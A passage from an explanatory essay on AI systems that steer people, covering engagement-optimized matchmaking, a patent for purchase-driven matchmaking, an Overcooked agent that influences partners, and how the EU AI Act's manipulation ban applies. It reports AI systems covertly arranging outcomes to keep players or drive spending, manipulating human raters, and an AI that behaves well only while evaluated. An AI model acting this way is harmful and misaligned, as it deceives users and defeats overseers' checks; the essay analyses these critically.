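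The finding is limited because the players were competing only with the clock, and the explanation presented the timer as a response to how well they played. Denisova and Cairns note that in games such as Mario Kart, experienced players may think it unfair when the game helps someone else. Neither experiment showed that players would enjoy a victory as much after being told that the level was made easier because they were about to quit.

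### Matchmaking that keeps people playing

Online games can adjust their difficulty by choosing a player's opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that players want a fair game. In *EOMM* (short for "engagement optimized matchmaking"), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) propose choosing whichever pairings make people least likely to stop playing. Most of the researchers worked at the games company Electronic Arts.

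The data covered 36.9 million one-on-one matches between 1.68 million players of one of the company's games. The table shows how many players stopped playing for at least a week after different runs of results, with the latest result listed last.

| Last three results | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Draw, loss, win; loss, loss, win; loss, draw, win; or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
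| Draw, loss, loss; loss, win, loss; or loss, draw, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players are less likely to stop playing after a win that follows two losses than after a third win in a row. Matchmaking software can exploit this by setting up a likely win for the player who seems most likely to stop without one. It estimates who would win each possible match and each player's risk of stopping after a win, a loss or a draw, then adds the two players' risks. A standard algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

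Suppose four people are waiting. Ana has lost her last two matches, while Ben, Cara and Dev have each won their last two. Ben is as good as Ana, Cara is weaker and Dev is stronger. Ignoring draws, Ana's risk is 2.6% if she wins and 5.1% if she loses, while each of the others has a risk of 3.7% after a win and 4.9% after a loss. If Ana has an 80% chance of beating Cara, her risk in that match is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 5.1 = 3.10%, and Cara's is 0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 4.9 = 4.66%. The match between the other two always adds 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 percentage points, because one of them will win and the other will lose.

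| Pairings | Ana's chance of winning | Ana's match | Other match | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben, Cara–Dev | 50% | 8.15 | 8.6 | 16.75 |
| Ana–Cara, Ben–Dev | 80% | 7.76 | 8.6 | 16.36 |
| Ana–Dev, Ben–Cara | 20% | 8.54 | 8.6 | 17.14 |

The software therefore gives Ana an opponent she will probably beat. She may think she has got her form back. Ben, who could have had an even match against Ana, has to play the stronger Dev instead. None of them can tell this from the match they are playing, because both players follow the rules and try to win.

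Chen and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations. With 500 players waiting, their method kept an average of 261.2 playing over the next eight hours, compared with 259.2 for pairing by skill. Across pools of 200 to 500 players, the average gain was 0.7%. With only 100 players waiting, pairing by skill did slightly better. Chen and colleagues also say the method would retain 15% more players after 20 rounds, but they calculated this by compounding the 0.7% gain, not by simulating 20 rounds.

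Even the smaller figure may be too optimistic. The same model was used to choose the pairings and to determine which simulated players quit, so the test assumed the model was accurate. Real players might not respond as it predicts. For example, people who lose three matches in a row may be more likely to quit because they are weaker or less keen. If so, arranging a win for them would help less than the table suggests.

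The software is rewarded when Ana returns, whether she had a good evening or meant to stop an hour ago. A defender could say that people stay because they are having more fun, so the software is only giving them what they want, and that may be true of Ana. Chen and colleagues point out that a company could replace retention with another goal, such as spending.

### Matchmaking that encourages spending

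In 2017 Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, obtained a US patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases. In one example, the software matches a newer player who wants to become a sniper with an expert who uses a rifle that the game sells. If the newer player buys the rifle, the software can choose a match in which the rifle works especially well, so that the player feels good about the purchase. Activision said that the work was exploratory and that it had not used the system in a game.

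The first match resembles an advertisement, since the player sees what the rifle can do in expert hands. The second is more misleading because the software has picked the conditions. Every hit is real, but the player will overestimate how useful the rifle is in general. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people's choices between two squares misled them in a similar way, by choosing when they would see genuine wins.

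In 2020, three players sued Electronic Arts in California, alleging that it adjusted the difficulty of its sports games to make people spend more on packs of randomly selected virtual athletes. The company denied this. The players dropped the case in 2021, after the company gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers, so no court ruled on the claim.

The players needed that access because they couldn't have settled the question by playing. A losing streak looks the same whether or not the software arranged it, and the people who played *Don't Starve* found convincing signs of an adaptation that wasn't there. Honest companies therefore also have a reason to let outsiders inspect their matchmaking, because they can't easily clear themselves of suspicion otherwise.

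Fair matches may also be better for business than the simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest. In 2024 Activision reported that when it tested giving skill less weight in Call of Duty's matchmaking, most players became less likely to return.

### A partner that improves someone's play

An AI partner can also steer a player towards a better result within the game. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied this in a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out.

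The researchers wanted software that could influence people who play imperfectly, without letting it experiment on them, so they trained it on recordings of people playing with each other. None of the recordings for the first experiment showed anyone successfully influencing a partner in the way the new tasks required, but the software could learn to do so by combining behavior from different recordings. In one recording, a player might pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on a counter. In another, a player might notice a plate nearby, pick it up and serve the soup. From these, the software could learn that leaving a plate near someone gets them to serve.

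This helped in a kitchen where the team earned double if the human delivered the soup. In one game, the software put a plate beside its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the person dropped an onion to serve the soup. Ten people played with the software and several alternatives, and teams scored higher with it than with programs that imitated the recorded players or had learned by playing with copies of themselves.

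In the second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The software estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. If the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the software stood in the way. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, it went back to its own tasks. The same ten people took part, and teams again scored higher with this software than with the alternatives.

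To check that the improvement came from influencing people, the researchers also paired each program with a scripted cook that always fetched onions. All the programs then did about equally well, so the new program's advantage did not come just from cooking better. Teams also earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence, because every game starts with empty pots and no team can deliver anything until the first soup is ready.

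The higher scores don't show what people learned. Someone who finds the onions blocked has a good reason to fetch tomatoes, but she may conclude only that her partner is always in the way. Her actions can change without any lasting change in what she knows, as with the tower-building robot of Parekh and colleagues. A better test would be to give her a new partner who never blocks anything and see whether she still chooses tomatoes. The software might have taught her more by displaying a sign that tomato soup is worth double.

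Hong and colleagues describe such agents as implicit coaches and warn that the same ability does harm when the agent has the wrong objective. In the kitchen, the objective was the team's score. If the person knows about the bonus and wants a high score too, the agent's blocking is pushy, but it serves a shared goal and she can see it happening. The matchmaking software also chooses situations for their effect on people, but they can't see it doing so, and its goal of getting them to play again isn't part of the game.

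A single system can both teach and manipulate. A chess program that picks opponents just above a player's level may make him better and also keep him up until two in the morning. Its designers could separate the two effects by rewarding the program for how much a player's rating rises per hour, regardless of how many hours he plays. The program would then have no incentive to arrange an easy win to keep him from stopping. The cooking agent similarly gained nothing from an extra round, because it played rounds of fixed length.

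## The EU ban on manipulative AI techniques

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025 as part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only if it changes what people decide and does significant harm. A games company could therefore reward its software for keeping people up until two in the morning without breaking the ban.

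### What a regulator has to show

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
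4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. If a chatbot lies to a user who then comes to harm for an unrelated reason, the ban doesn't apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

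### The three techniques

The Act doesn't define the techniques, so the guidelines matter a good deal. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and physical sensations that people perceive only unconsciously. But the Commission also describes them more broadly, as techniques that leave a person unaware of an influence, "how it works, or its effects" on their decisions. Under that wording, the robot arm that secretly teaches a woman its weight could be using a subliminal technique, because she feels every movement but doesn't know how the movements affect her estimate. A court might prefer a reading closer to the examples, since the broad one would cover a lot of ordinary teaching.

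Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. They need not be secret, since the Act's preamble (*Recital 29*, European Commission) also covers influences that people notice but can't control or resist. The law therefore departs from the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, under which a company could always clear itself by disclosing the influence.

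Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, which can be conveyed through behaviour as well as words and pictures. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and stops misbehaving until the evaluation is over. A car that drives as if it won't brake, when in fact it would, deceives other drivers in a similar way.

### Why effect can be enough

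The European Commission says the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word seems to require intent. A system might pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. It might also learn them because its training rewards whatever human raters approve of, and manipulating the raters earns approval. The Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on this point.

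The ban doesn't require intent at two later stages either. The technique need only have the effect of distorting behaviour, and under Recital 29 the company need not have meant to cause significant harm. If the law required intent, a company could protect itself by never finding out what its software had learned. For example, matchmaking software that minimises the risk of players quitting can give a player a false idea of how well she is playing, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

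The Commission excludes incidental manipulation from the ban, provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may also fall outside the ban if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health care.

Suppose a faulty sensor makes a robot arm lag more than usual for a day, and its user wrongly concludes that the arm is heavy. The lag's effect on the user is incidental. But if training preserves the extra lag because users who feel clumsy buy more assistance, the system has learned a technique, even if no engineer asked for it. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the lag persists because it increases the system's reward.

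### Distorted decisions and lawful persuasion

A material distortion requires more than a minor influence. To interpret the term, the Commission looks to EU consumer law, under which authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts decisions. This matters for software that steers people with real events, such as a video game matchmaking system that puts a player in the match where their newly bought rifle will work best.

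The average consumer is a poor benchmark for judging software that adapts to one person, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* argues about personalised messages. The point applies even more strongly to a planner that models how a particular user learns, because the planner may choose an influence because it works on her, even if it would not affect most people.

According to the Commission, to make an informed decision people need to know their options, the risks of each, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Few people who use an adaptive game or robot know how it might affect their behaviour. Undisclosed steering therefore often leaves people less than fully informed, but the ban applies only if the steering appreciably impairs their ability to decide and changes their decision. The woman who has learned her arm's true weight, for example,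 is better able to decide how much assistance to buy than before.

The ban's requirement that a technique change someone's decision is also hard to meet when the technique works by shifting odds. In the data from Electronic Arts, 5.1% of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, compared with about 2.6% after two losses and then a win. Even if the win caused the whole difference, arranging a win instead of a third loss for 1,000 players would change the decisions of only about 25. Either way, another 26 would stop and 949 would play on, and nobody could tell which players were in which group. A regulator could still show that the technique works on the players as a whole, but would then have to show that continuing to play significantly harmed those 25 people.

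The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the guidelines, a system may appeal to people's emotions if it does so openly and gives them accurate information. A coaching chatbot that shows a patient how much further she walked today than on Monday would count as lawful persuasion, even if its designers chose the comparison to make her proud.

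### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines use five factors to judge whether it is significant: severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and duration and reversibility. Reversibility is therefore used only to judge how bad a harm is, not whether the influence was legitimate. This means the ban doesn't cover a secret lesson that lasts for life if it harms nobody.

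Recital 29 recognises that harm may accumulate over time, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. If so, a regulator can't reach the threshold by adding up small losses across a city. If 50,000 commuters each lost 83 minutes a year to driverless cars, as in the earlier example, the total of about 69,000 hours wouldn't be enough on that reading.

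Some manipulation is therefore lawful under the Act because it does too little harm. The example in the guidelines is a music service that detects its users' moods and recommends songs to match them, while avoiding too much depressing music.

### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to identify one of the three techniques or show that the system impaired an informed decision.

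One example in the guidelines is an AI toy that keeps children interested by encouraging them to complete increasingly risky challenges. Another is a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The harms in these examples, physical injury and financial loss, are easy to identify.

A children's game with addictive rewards is harder to judge. The 5Rights Foundation, in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, welcomes the guidelines for explicitly recognising the risks of addictive design. Suppose a game learns when each child is about to stop, and gives them an unpredictable reward just before they do. Ten more minutes of play is hardly significant harm, but losing an hour's sleep every night for a school term may well be, and the software could be doing the same thing in both cases. A regulator would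 need evidence gathered over months, although it could set a lower threshold than for adults, because risks that are acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children.

Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not protect a man who keeps playing a game because he is lonely, unless one of those factors is also involved. He would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which also covers the exploitation of other weaknesses but applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

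### Four AI partners under the ban

| System | Technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that secretly teaches its true weight | Possibly subliminal or deceptive | Unlikely | No | Allowed |
| Car that merges assertively when there is room | Probably none | No, since the driver has a good reason to brake | Rarely | Allowed |
| Rehabilitation robot that understates a patient's effort | Deceptive | Yes, if the patient would have chosen to press less hard | Possible | Allowed if it is lawful treatment, or if it does no significant harm |
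| Matchmaking that arranges wins to keep people playing | Possibly deceptive | For a few players | Rarely | Usually allowed |

Small changes to the facts can alter these results. Suppose the arm's maker teaches the woman a false weight so that she keeps paying €100 a month for assistance. If she pays for the whole first year instead of stopping after three months, she loses €900. For someone living on disability benefits, that could be significant financial harm. The company might break both parts of the ban, by deceiving her and by exploiting a dependence that stems from her disability.

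If the car bluffs that it won't brake and a driver swerves into a cyclist, the harm is significant, but the ban may not apply to the car. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a rule for high-risk AI systems related to products that have certain safety laws of their own, including motor vehicles. Only a few named articles of the Act apply to those systems, and Article 5 isn't one of them. Read literally, the rule exempts high-risk driving software from the ban. The word "only" makes it difficult to argue that the ban still applies because legislators meant to spare carmakers duplicate safety requirements, not to permit manipulation on the road.

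The same problem may now affect some robots. In 2026 the EU moved its machinery regulation into the group of laws that includes those on vehicles, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Whether the ban applies to a particular robot arm may therefore depend on which product law covers it and whether its software counts as high-risk.

The rehabilitation robot is the only one of the four that the preamble makes special provision for. According to Recital 29, the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical practices, including physical rehabilitation and psychological treatment, that meet the applicable legal and medical standards, such as explicit consent. A clinic could rely on this passage if its patients had agreed that the screen would sometimes understate their effort, but would find that much harder if it had told them nothing. Even then, if a patient unknowingly pressed with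 12 newtons instead of 10 and wasn't injured, the clinic wouldn't have broken this ban, though it might have broken the rules on consent to treatment.

Any significant harm from the matchmaking system is most likely to be financial. A player who spends his savings on virtual athletes has suffered serious financial harm, but the regulator would need the company's records to link that harm to the matches the software arranged.

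Most experiments with systems like these fall outside the Act because it excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company that tests a new way of influencing drivers on public roads therefore can't rely on the testing exclusion.

### Too narrow, or narrow for good reason?

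The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. Critics called it unclear and too weak. Matija Franklin and colleagues argued in 2022 that it should also recognise harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final text partly addressed these criticisms by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, and financial harm.

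The EU didn't add lost time as a harm in its own right. If it had, the puzzle game that keeps a man playing would be much easier to challenge, since time may be all he loses. But almost every television series that ends an episode on a cliffhanger would be easier to challenge too, unless the law also set a limit on how much lost time was acceptable.

The Future of Privacy Forum still considers the threshold high and some of the conditions highly subjective. Companies could also complain about the subjectivity, since they have to predict whether an authority will find that their software appreciably impaired someone's decision.

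The European Commission defends a narrow reading by arguing that violations of these bans interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. Such high fines are a good reason not to lower the threshold too far. A developer of tutoring software shouldn't have to worry that leaving an exercise unexplained could cost a share of worldwide turnover. Other laws can also cover lesser wrongs. EU consumer law, for example, bans unfair commercial practices without requiring significant harm, whether or not they involve AI.

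This defence is more convincing for people who are consumers, such as someone who buys virtual athletes, because consumer law also protects them. The commuter isn't a customer of the driverless car company, and a worker who carries tables with a robot didn't buy the robot. If the AI influences their behaviour in a way that harms them only slightly, the ban doesn't apply and consumer law won't protect them either.

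### The law in December 2026

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, even if they have never used the system.

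In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged but added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

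Unlike the ban on manipulation, the new bans don't require a regulator to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that significant harm followed. A company breaks them by selling a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could in principle write a similar rule for a specific kind of steering, such as deceiving users of assistive devices about their own abilities. A rule against manipulation in general would be much harder to write, because an observer who sees only a robot's movements can't recognise manipulation the way they can recognise a forbidden image.

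A second proposal would lower the threshold for companies that deal with consumers. On 11 November 2026, the Commission published its draft Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar rule already covers online platforms, but this one would cover any trader with an online interface. Games that price items in paid-for virtual currency would also have to show the prices in real money.

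Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. This could help the man with the free puzzle game, who may never have bought anything. If the company secretly gave him an easier board to keep him playing, a regulator could argue that it had distorted such a decision, without having to show significant harm. The company might reply that the board is part of the game he chose to play, not a deceptive interface. The draft also recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has a fixed list of vulnerabilities. The draft might therefore cover a player whose wife had recently died, but probably not a player who had been beaten in three matches.

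The draft would let the Commission itself investigate some infringements that affect several countries, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It isn't law yet. When it was published in November, the European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. It would cover only how businesses treat consumers, so the commuter would still depend mainly on traffic law and the authorities that approve driverless cars.
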